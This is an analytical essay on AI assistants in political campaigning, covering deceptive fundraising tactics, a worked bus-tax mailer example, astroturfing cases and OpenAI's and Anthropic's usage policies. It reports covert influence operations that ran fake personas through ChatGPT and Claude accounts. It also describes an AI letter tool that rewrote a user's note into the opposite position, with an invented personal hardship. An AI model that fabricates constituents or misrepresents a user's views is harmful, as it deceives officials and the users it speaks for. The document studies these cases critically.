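Political fundraisers were using false urgency long before they had AI assistants. Recipients open only about a fifth of political emails, according to Deceptive Patterns, a website about misleading design, so campaigns work hard on subject lines. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, draws on more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and organizations sent during the 2020 US election cycle. It measures six tactics for getting people to open an email, three of which actively deceive the recipient. GESIS's *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails* reports that most of the 100,000 emails in an earlier version of the study used at least one of the six.

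Some political campaigns formatted the sender's name so that an email looked like part of an ongoing conversation, according to MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds*. Some people in the industry find some of these emails embarrassing. Blue State, an agency that works on such campaigns, criticised one for its misleading subject line and its "fanciful" offer to match donations. Deceptive Patterns cites an email that promised to triple any gift made before midnight.

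An assistant can object to some fundraising email tactics because they are deceptive, without having to judge their emotional effect. Putting "re:" in front of a first message falsely implies that the recipient has written before. A midnight deadline is false if the campaign will take the same gift on the same terms the next morning, and an offer to triple-match donations is false if no donor has agreed to pay the match. A scathing tone or a sensational subject line may be unpleasant, but it isn't a lie if the email delivers what the subject line promised.

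The assistant can ask who is matching the donations, up to what total, and what will happen at the deadline. If the campaign has to pay for its radio ads by Friday at five, the assistant can write a very urgent email about that. If there is no matching donor, the assistant should not mention a match, even if the campaign's tests show that mentioning one raises more money.

### The mailer about Route 7

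Suppose the town's transit budget pays for Route 7 only until June 30 and pays for every other route all year. The measure would fund Route 7 for five years. If it fails, residents can still book a van to the clinic a day ahead. The campaign for the tax sends the assistant this draft:

> FINAL NOTICE: YOUR BUS SERVICE WILL BE CANCELLED
>
> On June 30 they are taking away your bus. You will be trapped in your own home. When you need a doctor, who will come? Vote yes, before it's too late.

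The assistant should decline to polish it and offer a different version:

> Route 7 will stop running on June 30 unless the town finds new money. If you take it to the clinic, you would then have to book the van a day ahead or find a lift. That is hard when you no longer drive, and harder when you wake up ill. The bus measure would keep Route 7 running for five years. Please vote yes. Paid for by the campaign for the bus measure. The figures are in the town's transit budget.

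The second version is still meant to worry people, and it should, because the route really is going to close. These edits made the difference:

| Draft | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "FINAL NOTICE" | Replace it with a plain headline and name the sponsor | Readers could mistake the mailer for an official letter |
| "taking away your bus" | Name the route and the condition | Only one route is at risk, and the money could come from elsewhere |
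| "trapped in your own home" | Describe the van and the day's notice | The van will still run |
| "who will come?" | Delete | Ambulances don't depend on the measure |

The campaign should send the mailer to every address near the route. If the campaign wants to send it only to people who have responded to frightening letters before, the assistant should decline to prepare that version.

### The mailer about prices

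The opponents first asked for a warning that the new routes may miss people's streets. The draft route map keeps every existing stop, so the assistant should tell them that it can't support the warning and suggest a mailer about prices instead. Suppose the measure would add half a cent of tax to each dollar of purchases for five years, with groceries and prescriptions exempt. The opponents write:

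> They're coming for your grocery money. Prices in this town are about to explode, and the average household will pay $300 more a year. Soon you'll be choosing between food and medicine.

The assistant can check the $300 with simple arithmetic. At half a cent on the dollar, a household would have to spend $60,000 a year on taxed goods to pay that much. Someone who spends $800 a month on them would pay $4 a month, or $48 a year. An honest version could read:

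> On a fixed income, every price rise counts. The bus measure would raise the tax on clothes, furniture and household goods. If you spend $800 a month on taxed goods, you would pay $48 more a year, or $240 over five years, even if you never take the bus. Groceries and prescriptions are exempt, but most other things you buy are not. Please vote no. Paid for by the campaign against the bus measure.

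The assistant has removed the claim about groceries, replaced "explode" with an amount and cut the choice between food and medicine, since the measure taxes neither. It has added a five-year total, which makes the cost sound larger but is accurate and states the period. The sentence about exemptions has to stay, because retirees who are already worried about food prices would otherwise probably assume the tax applies to food.

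Neither campaign has to make the other's case in its mailer. The first mailer leaves out the cost of the tax and the second leaves out the closure of Route 7, as readers would expect from signed campaign mailers. The first is more frightening because losing the bus to the clinic is worse for most people who depend on it than paying $48 a year. If the tax were three cents on the dollar and Route 7 carried two passengers a day, the opponents would be justified in sending the more alarming mailer.

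## Astroturfing and hidden sponsors

In request (e), each bus campaign wants 300 public comments in the names of invented residents. The comments would give the false impression that 300 people wrote them, even if every sentence were accurate. An assistant that checked only the wording could miss this, since the comments could quote the transit budget correctly and describe the loss of Route 7 without exaggeration.

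Astroturfing can mislead its audience about who is speaking, how many people agree, or who is paying. Request (e) does all three. An unpaid volunteer who invented 300 neighbours would deceive the council just as much as a paid firm would.

Suppose instead that the campaign emails a template letter to its members, and 300 of them sign it and send it to the council. None of them wrote the letter, but nobody has lied to the council. The senders exist, each of them agreed with the letter, and the nearly identical wording shows that somebody organized them. Councillors can decide how much weight to give a signature on someone else's letter. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency often posts one representative letter to stand for thousands of identical ones.

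### Fake comments on net neutrality

The largest known case predates ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Arbel (2021) reported that the FCC received more than 22 million comments and that the New York Attorney General later found nearly 18 million of them were fake.

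Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC against net neutrality, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents per comment. The coalition hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers, to recruit commenters with gift cards and other prizes. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three suppliers of fake comments agreed to pay $615,000 after investigators found that the comments used millions of consumers' identities without their knowledge. One college student who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million fake comments, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021).

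The Attorney General found that the broadband industry had hidden its role, but not that it knew about the fraud. A bus campaign that pays a vendor for each comment and never asks where the names came from could end up in the same position. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* notes that three of the lead generators had also worked on more than 100 campaigns beyond net neutrality, which produced another million fake comments and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

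Repeated text exposed the forgers. Only 6% of the FCC comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. A language model can write every comment differently, so investigators can no longer rely on repetition to detect forgeries.

### Letters to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether officials would notice machine-written letters, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020, their student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote more based on those examples. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies, reasoning that a busy office would not answer a plainly robotic message.

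Legislators answered the GPT-3 letters only 2 percentage points less often than the students' letters. The response rates were almost the same on gun control and health policy. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate for GPT-3's letters was about 4 points lower. Some contained obvious mistakes, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson" that introduced her as a single father.

Much better models have replaced GPT-3, so such mistakes should now be rarer. But the letters in the experiment were all forged, some by the model and some by students. The experiment therefore shows that a model could replace a student at this kind of forgery, which students could already do fairly well. A reply is also weak evidence of influence, because an office may acknowledge a letter that doesn't affect the legislator's vote.

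### Comments to local officials in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules that would have discouraged the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract only a handful. A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform. A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired the company and did not say who paid him. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

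Agency staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied: two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to establish how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. There were other suspicious signs, including an email that thanked the agency's own executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

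The evidence does not fully support the headline about AI-generated comments. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, and said elsewhere that it had contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages. The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought they had almost certainly influenced the board, but nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

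Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails that supported a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. CiviClick was also involved there. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent San Francisco Bay Area regulators at least 85 letters opposing a rule on gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent the comments that carried their names. The regulators' staff noted the apparent local opposition and recommended a year's delay.

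Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the Council was campaigning against the rules. Neither organization has said what the money was for, so it may have been unrelated to the letters. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in several other American communities. These recent cases all favour fossil fuels, but people forge support for other causes too, as the student did with 7.7 million comments.

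### Covert networks and AI swarms

Influence operations use the same deception on social media. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, both probably from China. People in one group posed as Americans of various backgrounds and posted short comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

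Neither had much success, and most posts got little or no engagement. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, because it stayed on one platform and there was no sign that it reached a wider public. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, since it depends on data centres and was a target of false claims. It acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns that real Americans already had.

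Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents its cases as the most notable rather than typical. WDBO reports that in nine of them, groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to amplify one political view. The cases originated in Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions. In an earlier case, published by Anthropic in 2025, a commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. These interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

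Developers can report only the operations they find, so these figures would omit a network that persuaded people without being noticed. Operators can also run open-weight models on their own computers, where developers can't see their requests.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), an article in Science by Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, predicts that future operations will be harder to spot. The article uses "swarm" to mean a group of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past conversations, coordinate with each other and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. A swarm could join an online community and gradually create the impression that most members hold a certain view. The operations that OpenAI described in June, however, still depended on people asking for comments in batches.

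In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier were sceptical of such forecasts, arguing that misinformation was cheap to produce and plentiful before generative AI, and that its reach is limited by how much of it people want to read. The low engagement in OpenAI's report supports their argument, as does the experiment in which eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed opinions. But the argument is weaker for request (e), because it is the council's job to receive letters, so a fake resident who writes to it doesn't have to compete for attention as one on social media does.

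### How fake letters devalue real ones

Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require American federal agencies to consider the volume of public comments and puts more emphasis on the substance of the arguments. Both men once read public comments for the government, and they say that a high count can still indicate support or opposition, and it also attracts the press.

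The federal comment website used to ask how many people a comment represented and accept any number up to 999,999, so anyone could inflate the count with a single comment. Marcum and Haddad tested this on one proposal, and its total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question on 4 September 2026, but old totals remain. A maintenance order for one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated that number, but they know of no other explanation.

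A town council has fewer letters and is easier to mislead. Suppose 100 residents write about the bus tax, 40 for it and 60 against:

| Letters the council receives | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine letters only | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| The campaign for the tax adds 300 fakes | 340 | 60 | 15% |
| Both campaigns add 300 fakes | 340 | 360 | 51% |

If only one campaign forges letters, the council sees the wrong majority. If both do, it sees an almost even split and loses the information in the real letters. Neither campaign gains much when both forge, but each has a reason to forge if it expects the other to.

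Fake letters cause a different harm when they are discovered. Suppose the council learns that 300 of the 340 letters for the tax are fake but can't tell which. Each letter then has a 12% chance of being genuine, so the council probably won't believe a woman who wrote about her trips to the clinic. The fakes have done the most damage to the side they were supposed to help. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to rely more on polls and town meetings as letters lose credibility. But a small town may not be able to afford a poll, and people who work evenings or can't leave home may miss the meeting.

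Fake comments can mislead a council even if it ignores how many it receives. For example, a comment from an invented resident who says she missed dialysis because the bus was late is false evidence about the bus service.

### The case for anonymity

The hardest objection to rules against astroturfing is that people often have good reasons to hide their names. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, but others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The Ohio Elections Commission fined her $100 under a law that required authors to identify themselves. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that applying this law to her leaflets violated the First Amendment.

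The majority reasoned that anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation and lets readers judge an argument without prejudice against its author. It cited a long tradition that includes the Federalist Papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published as "Publius". Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that people who don't have to sign their names find it easier to lie. The majority answered that Ohio already had laws against false statements in campaigns and could enforce those directly.

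The First Amendment limits governments, so a developer can lawfully set stricter rules for its assistant. But the Court's reasons apply to a product that so many people use to write. A bus driver who opposes the tax may fear her manager, and a shopkeeper who supports it may fear losing customers, so an assistant that demanded their names would be useless to both.

An assistant can protect these people and still refuse request (e), because an anonymous letter only withholds the writer's name, while an invented crowd misleads readers about how many people hold a view. A councillor can see that a letter is unsigned and discount it, but she has no such warning when she reads 300 letters signed with invented names. McIntyre's leaflets come close to the line, since the signature suggested a group and she acted mostly alone, with some help from her son and a friend. But readers could not have taken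 the signature as evidence of how many parents agreed with her. Three men shared the name Publius, which made them look like fewer people than they were.

Hidden money is harder to judge. Donors can face retaliation too, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, did not have to give Alabama its membership list. But in *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring the sponsors of election ads to be disclosed, because voters can judge a message better when they know who paid for it. A company that spends $150,000 on a letter campaign is less likely than McIntyre to suffer for its opinions, and readers can infer more about its motives from its identity.

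### Unclear cases

Suppose the campaign for the tax pays a local food blogger $500 to post about late-night buses. She is a real person and may well agree with every word, but her followers will assume she raised the subject herself. The assistant can write the post and include a sentence saying the campaign paid for it. If the campaign wants that sentence removed, the assistant should decline, even where the law would allow the omission.

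If a bus company that would gain from a council measure asks its drivers to write to the council, the letters come from real people who know more about their passengers than most councillors do. But a request from an employer can feel like an order. The assistant can draft an invitation that says writing is voluntary and that the company won't check who did. Each letter should mention the writer's job, because presenting the drivers as passengers with no connection to the company would be misleading.

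Volunteers who agree to post on the same evening are doing ordinary political work and don't have to announce the plan in every post. The campaign becomes deceptive if they claim that nobody asked them to write, or if one of them posts from ten accounts.

AI has made letter-writing tools harder to classify. In July 2026, a nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted residents around Knoxville, Tennessee, offering to help them write to officials in favour of licence-plate cameras made by Flock. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reports that one recipient, Ashley Smith, noticed she would get a draft only if she supported the cameras. The text message revealed little about who was behind it, although the group's website described a role for Flock. The group said it had designed the campaign independently to help residents share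 their experiences. The county commission voted to cancel the Flock contract anyway.

A campaign is entitled to offer letters only to its supporters, as campaigns with printed templates always have. The better complaint is that the text message should have disclosed Flock's involvement. The same group also ran a letter tool that favoured a merger between the film studios Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. Antell (2026), in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, describes typing a short note thanking California's attorney general for opposing the deal. The tool returned a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and included an invented memory of struggling to find work.

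Antell opposes the merger and could have deleted the draft, but a supporter in a hurry might have sent its invented hardship to a law enforcement official as their own. In *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (2026), Antell reports that a spokesman conceded that this should not have happened, said thousands of real Californians had taken part, and promised better safeguards. The tool appears to have gone offline afterward.

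A more subtle problem arises if 300 real supporters agree to sign a letter and the campaign asks for 300 differently worded versions. The supporters and their opinions are real, but councillors will think that each person composed a letter. Kreps and Kriner note that officials have historically treated the effort of writing as a sign of how much people care. The assistant shouldn't vary the wording just to conceal that the letters share a source. It can help each supporter put her own reasons into words, so that the differences between the letters reflect differences between the supporters.

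### Websites written for chatbots

A campaign can also fake support to influence chatbots. About 25% of eligible American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to an estimate in The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. The article, by Reuters, describes a strategy that a consulting firm prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots to find, material for YouTube and Reddit, and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite. It would then track the chatbots' answers and change the content until the answers reflected the candidate's platform. Minogue's campaign did not respond to questions, so it is unclear how much of the strategy it adopted. Such services cost from a few hundred dollars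 a month to tens of thousands.

Much of this is legitimate. A candidate who publishes clear positions on her own website helps chatbots describe them correctly. The consulting firm's chief executive argued that a chatbot will otherwise rely on whatever it finds. Paid placements are riskier because a chatbot may repeat an article's claims without the "sponsored" label that a human reader may see, accidentally hiding the sponsor. Campaign staff who post on Reddit as if they were undecided voters are astroturfing, whether people or chatbots read the posts.

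The assistant can write a question-and-answer page for each bus campaign's own website, with sources for the route map and the tax rate. It should refuse to build ten "independent" transit blogs that all recommend the same vote. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited fake accounts and networks of sites built to steer AI answers. When a voter asks about the measure, the assistant should also attribute what it finds, for example by writing "the campaign against the tax says", so that she knows who is making the claim.

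### American disclosure rules

Federal law requires political committees to say who paid for their ads, as must anyone who buys an ad urging people to elect or defeat a federal candidate. Ads about a local ballot measure, such as a town's vote on a bus tax, fall under state law instead. Most states require a "paid for by" line on ads about ballot measures, though the details and spending thresholds vary.

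U.S. disclosure rules leave gaps where astroturfing is easiest. The Federal Election Commission's 2022 rule on internet ads covers messages that a campaign pays to place on someone else's website or app, but it doesn't require an influencer to disclose in a post that a campaign paid her. Federal lobbying law doesn't require sponsors to report what they spend persuading the public to write to officials. California requires automated accounts to disclose that they are bots if they try to influence people about politics, but that law predates ChatGPT and doesn't mention AI. It probably wouldn't apply to a letter that an assistant drafts and a person sends.

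Rules on calls are stricter. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The following month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law on automated calls. Campaigns therefore generally need consent before using such a voice to call people's mobile phones, and the message must identify who is responsible for it. The FCC later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million for disguising the number they came from. The ruling on AI voices doesn't cover AI systems that answer voters' texts.

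### What to do with request (e)

The assistant should refuse to write the 300 comments for either campaign. It doesn't need to examine the arguments or ask about the budget, since better facts would only make the forgery more convincing. Leaving the names blank makes no difference if the campaign still plans to invent the signatories. A promise to find 300 matching residents later doesn't help either, because those people would be signing accounts of experiences that aren't theirs.

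Other requests are less explicit. A staff member might ask for thirty letters to the council "in different voices", which could be material for a training session or a small version of request (e). The assistant should ask who will sign them. It won't always get an honest answer, and if a campaign requests each letter in a separate conversation, the assistant may never have a reason to ask.

The campaign for the tax probably wants the council to see that residents support the buses. The assistant can offer a template for people who do:

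> Dear council members,
>
> I live on [your street] and I support the bus measure. [If you like, add a sentence or two about how it would affect you.] Route 7 will stop running on June 30 unless the town finds new money, and the measure would keep it running for five years. Please back it.
>
> [Your name]
>
> The campaign for the bus measure provided this template.

The opponents' version would describe the half-cent tax, mention that groceries and prescriptions are exempt, and name their campaign at the bottom. If either campaign wants an online tool that helps residents write letters, the assistant should use the resident's own opinion and experiences and show her the finished letter before it goes out. If she says she disagrees with the campaign, the tool should tell her that it only writes letters supporting the campaign's side.

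The assistant can also draft a petition, a signed submission from the campaign, or a short guide to speaking at a council meeting. A campaign with 40 supporters will get only 40 letters, but it can make them more useful by asking each supporter to include something the council doesn't already know, such as which evening bus was full or how long the clinic van took to arrive.

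## How developers have written the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit request (e), the 300 comments from invented residents, but they disagree about several of the others. OpenAI's rules forbid writing a bus campaign separate leaflets for renters and retirees, even if a staff member checks every word, while Anthropic allows the leaflets as long as they are honest.

A developer can restrict who political messages target, for example by barring content aimed at particular groups. It can restrict scale and delivery, for example by helping a campaign with a speech but not with ten thousand emails. Or it can restrict deception and leave campaigns free to choose their audience and volume. OpenAI relies heavily on restrictions on audience and scale, while Anthropic now relies mainly on restrictions on deception. But OpenAI also bans fake letters, and Anthropic also bans automated messages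 to voters at scale if they hide their artificial origin.

### Audience and scale at OpenAI

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows the model to write political persuasion for the general public, but not content designed to manipulate the views of specific people or demographic groups. One of several red lines for all OpenAI models also prohibits "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

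The rule's scope depends on what "manipulate" means. A truthful leaflet for renters is acceptable if the word means deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, but forbidden if it covers any attempt to change the political views of a chosen group. Philosophers haven't settled the definition, so a model that has to apply the rule in a few seconds will probably apply it inconsistently.

OpenAI gives each instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override rules at the top two levels, so a campaign software vendor couldn't switch one off by telling the model that its customers are trustworthy. Many other instructions are defaults. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. A speechwriter can therefore ask for one side of an argument without breaking any rule.

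OpenAI limits scale in its usage policies, which apply to customers. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use OpenAI's products to help someone draft a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver. The campaign may also use them to brainstorm slogans, summarize polls, write internal memos and analyse its data.

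A campaign may not use OpenAI's products to create campaign emails, texts, posts or comments at scale, or to decide which voter should get which message. It also can't use them to run a public chatbot or connect its messages to another company's distribution tools. OpenAI specifically forbids individualized or segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The restrictions apply to everyone, from a national party to a retiree who wants to email 500 neighbours about a bus tax.

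OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This is an argument for caution while norms develop, and it doesn't imply that a segmented message is wrong in itself. In an update on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI confirmed that the limits were still in force and that it would not run political ads on its platform. Neither document gives a date or condition for ending the limits, which makes it hard to judge whether the delay has achieved anything.

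Some ordinary requests fit both lists. OpenAI allows translation but warns campaigns against any workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content". Translating a leaflet into Spanish before it goes to 3,000 homes fits both descriptions. The Model Spec also allows a persuasive flyer for the whole town, so ChatGPT might write one, but OpenAI could still restrict the account of a campaign that printed and distributed it.

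### Anthropic's changes from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic started with a much wider ban. Rijo lists five versions of its policy, beginning in September 2023. Before June 2024, Anthropic barred businesses from using its products for political advocacy or lobbying, or to create targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced clearer definitions and a single set of rules for businesses and consumers.

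Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, barred users from promoting a particular "political candidate, party, issue or position", soliciting votes or donations, or lobbying officials on policy. Taken literally, this ruled out all five requests from both bus campaigns, as well as helping a resident with a letter asking the council for a bus shelter. A ban that broad blocks much of ordinary civic life unless the company doesn't enforce it.

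In August 2025, Anthropic replaced its broad ban with bans on deception, voter targeting and the disruption of democratic processes. It described the activity it still prohibited as "misleading or invasive". In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company said it had adopted the broad ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. It still considered the risks prominent, but users had complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing.

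From 15 September 2025, a bus campaign could ask Claude for a speech or for twenty honest versions of an ad, but it still could not ask for what the policy called "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". This clearly ruled out letters based on voters' individual records, but it was less clear whether it ruled out a leaflet for all renters. Under this version, the California congressional campaign that connected its database to Claude in 2026 could ask how many doors volunteers had knocked on, but not which voters should get a message about their own medical bills.

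Anthropic removed the targeting ban from the next version of its policy. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) was published on 8 October but took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterms, so the ban stayed in force for the whole campaign. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, summarizes the elections section as now focused on deceiving voters and disrupting elections.

Anthropic says most of the updates clarify existing rules and describes the elections section as refocused. It has explained more about the new section on deceptive campaigns, which covers commercial as well as political deception. It says state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

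Dropping the targeting ban changed the policy rather than just clarifying it, because it allowed something the previous version had forbidden. The 2025 argument against blanket bans partly supports the change. A strict reading of the old rule, for example, would have stopped Claude from helping a campaign answer a voter who had emailed about evening buses and given her address. But Anthropic had also called such targeting invasive, and letters based on people's private data are as invasive now as they were a year ago. Protecting voters from them now depends on the rest of the policy.

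### What Anthropic still prohibits

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans fake personas, accounts and organizations that mislead people about where a message came from or how widely people share a view. It also bans misrepresenting or intentionally concealing who sponsored a message meant to influence the public or officials. The food blogger whom the bus campaign pays $500 could use Claude to write her post, but not if she and the campaign agreed to hide the payment. The policy also prohibits building or selling tools for such deceptive campaigns.

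In elections, Claude's users may not spread false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies or voting procedures. They may not fabricate statements from real candidates, pass off synthetic media as genuine, or use deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting. Campaigns can use Claude to send automated texts to voters, but the texts must not conceal their artificial origin. A chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI at the start of each session or in the product's interface. OpenAI, by contrast, forbids campaigns to run such chatbots at all.

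There is no general duty to label a leaflet that Claude helped to write. If every leaflet written with a chatbot's help had to carry a label, nearly all leaflets would soon have one, and it wouldn't show whether their claims were true. The lack of a general duty may still disappoint voters who want campaigns to disclose AI-generated content.

Several privacy rules still limit targeting. Anthropic prohibits collecting or misusing private information such as health data without permission, which probably covers a data broker's guess that a voter has a disability. It also prohibits tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, including by analysing data collected earlier. A campaign that searched a voter's old posts for signs of panic would probably break that rule. It might also break the ban on systems that infer people's emotions, although a lasting tendency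 to panic isn't quite an emotion.

Another privacy rule forbids combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without people's agreement, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Because the policy no longer prohibits personalized campaign targeting as such, the rule may not cover a broker that compiles profiles for honest campaigns, though privacy law and the other restrictions would still apply.

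Two other clauses resemble Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. One bans products and services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing decisions. The other bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, including on the basis of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Unlike the Act, neither clause requires proof of significant harm. It is unclear how far either applies to request (d), because a single mailer may not count as a product or service, and the examples of exploitation are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection.

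Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Its wording on penalties has also become broader. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to act if it learned that a customer had violated the policy, and can now act if it suspects a violation, though it has added warnings to the possible responses. So an honest campaign has more reason than before to keep a record of its sources and sponsors.

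### How the assistant should speak for itself

The rules for what an assistant asserts on its own behalf are in the developers' behaviour specifications.

Claude's constitution sets a high standard of honesty for Claude's sincere assertions. Claude should not lie to the people it talks to or try to create false impressions, even with technically true statements. Writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying, because both know that Claude isn't speaking for itself. Claude can therefore write for both bus campaigns without contradicting itself, but whether it should help with a particular message depends on the harm it might do.

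The constitution also forbids Claude to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them. These standards are about Claude's own conduct, so they apply most directly to a voter who asks Claude for help with her ballot and less directly to a retiree who reads a mailer Claude helped write.

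Anthropic wants Claude, by default, to give balanced information on political subjects, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Claude should also be willing to make the best case for a view it doesn't hold, in terms that supporters of that view would recognize. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to avoid manipulating users or hiding relevant facts and viewpoints to nudge them. Neither company's commitment to balance stops its assistant from writing a one-sided speech when a user asks for one, and campaigns would have no use for an assistant that added the opponents' best argument to every speech.

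### The five requests under each set of rules

The table applies OpenAI's audience rule, its campaigning restrictions and Anthropic's current policy to the bus campaigns. The answers are the same for both sides.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's campaigning rules | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A speech | Allowed | Allowed if a person delivers it | Allowed if it doesn't mislead |
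| (b) Twenty versions of an ad | Allowed for a general audience | Almost certainly barred | Allowed if the claims are accurate and the sponsor isn't hidden |
| (c) Versions for renters and retirees | Unclear: depends on what counts as manipulating a group | Barred, even after human review | Allowed if honest |
| (c) Letters to named voters | Unclear, and barred if manipulative | Barred, even after human review | Allowed with ordinary data; unclear for some inferred traits |
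| (d) A mailer playing on older residents' fear | Probably barred as worded | Probably barred | False version barred; unclear for a true one that exploits a weakness |
| (e) Comments from invented residents | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Request (b) fits OpenAI's description of scaled messaging, because the campaign wants to adapt an ad repeatedly and then show the winning version to the whole town, though the company's list of prohibited examples doesn't include the request in those words. The campaign could argue that testing drafts on a survey sample is internal research. That might cover analyzing the answers, which OpenAI allows, but probably not the ads.

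The mailer in (d) is similar. OpenAI's examples are mostly digital and don't include paper mail, but the company says they are not exhaustive. If a mailer to every address near Route 7 counts as scaled messaging, both the honest version and the frightening one are forbidden. But under the Model Spec and Anthropic's policy, whether the mailer is allowed depends on its wording.

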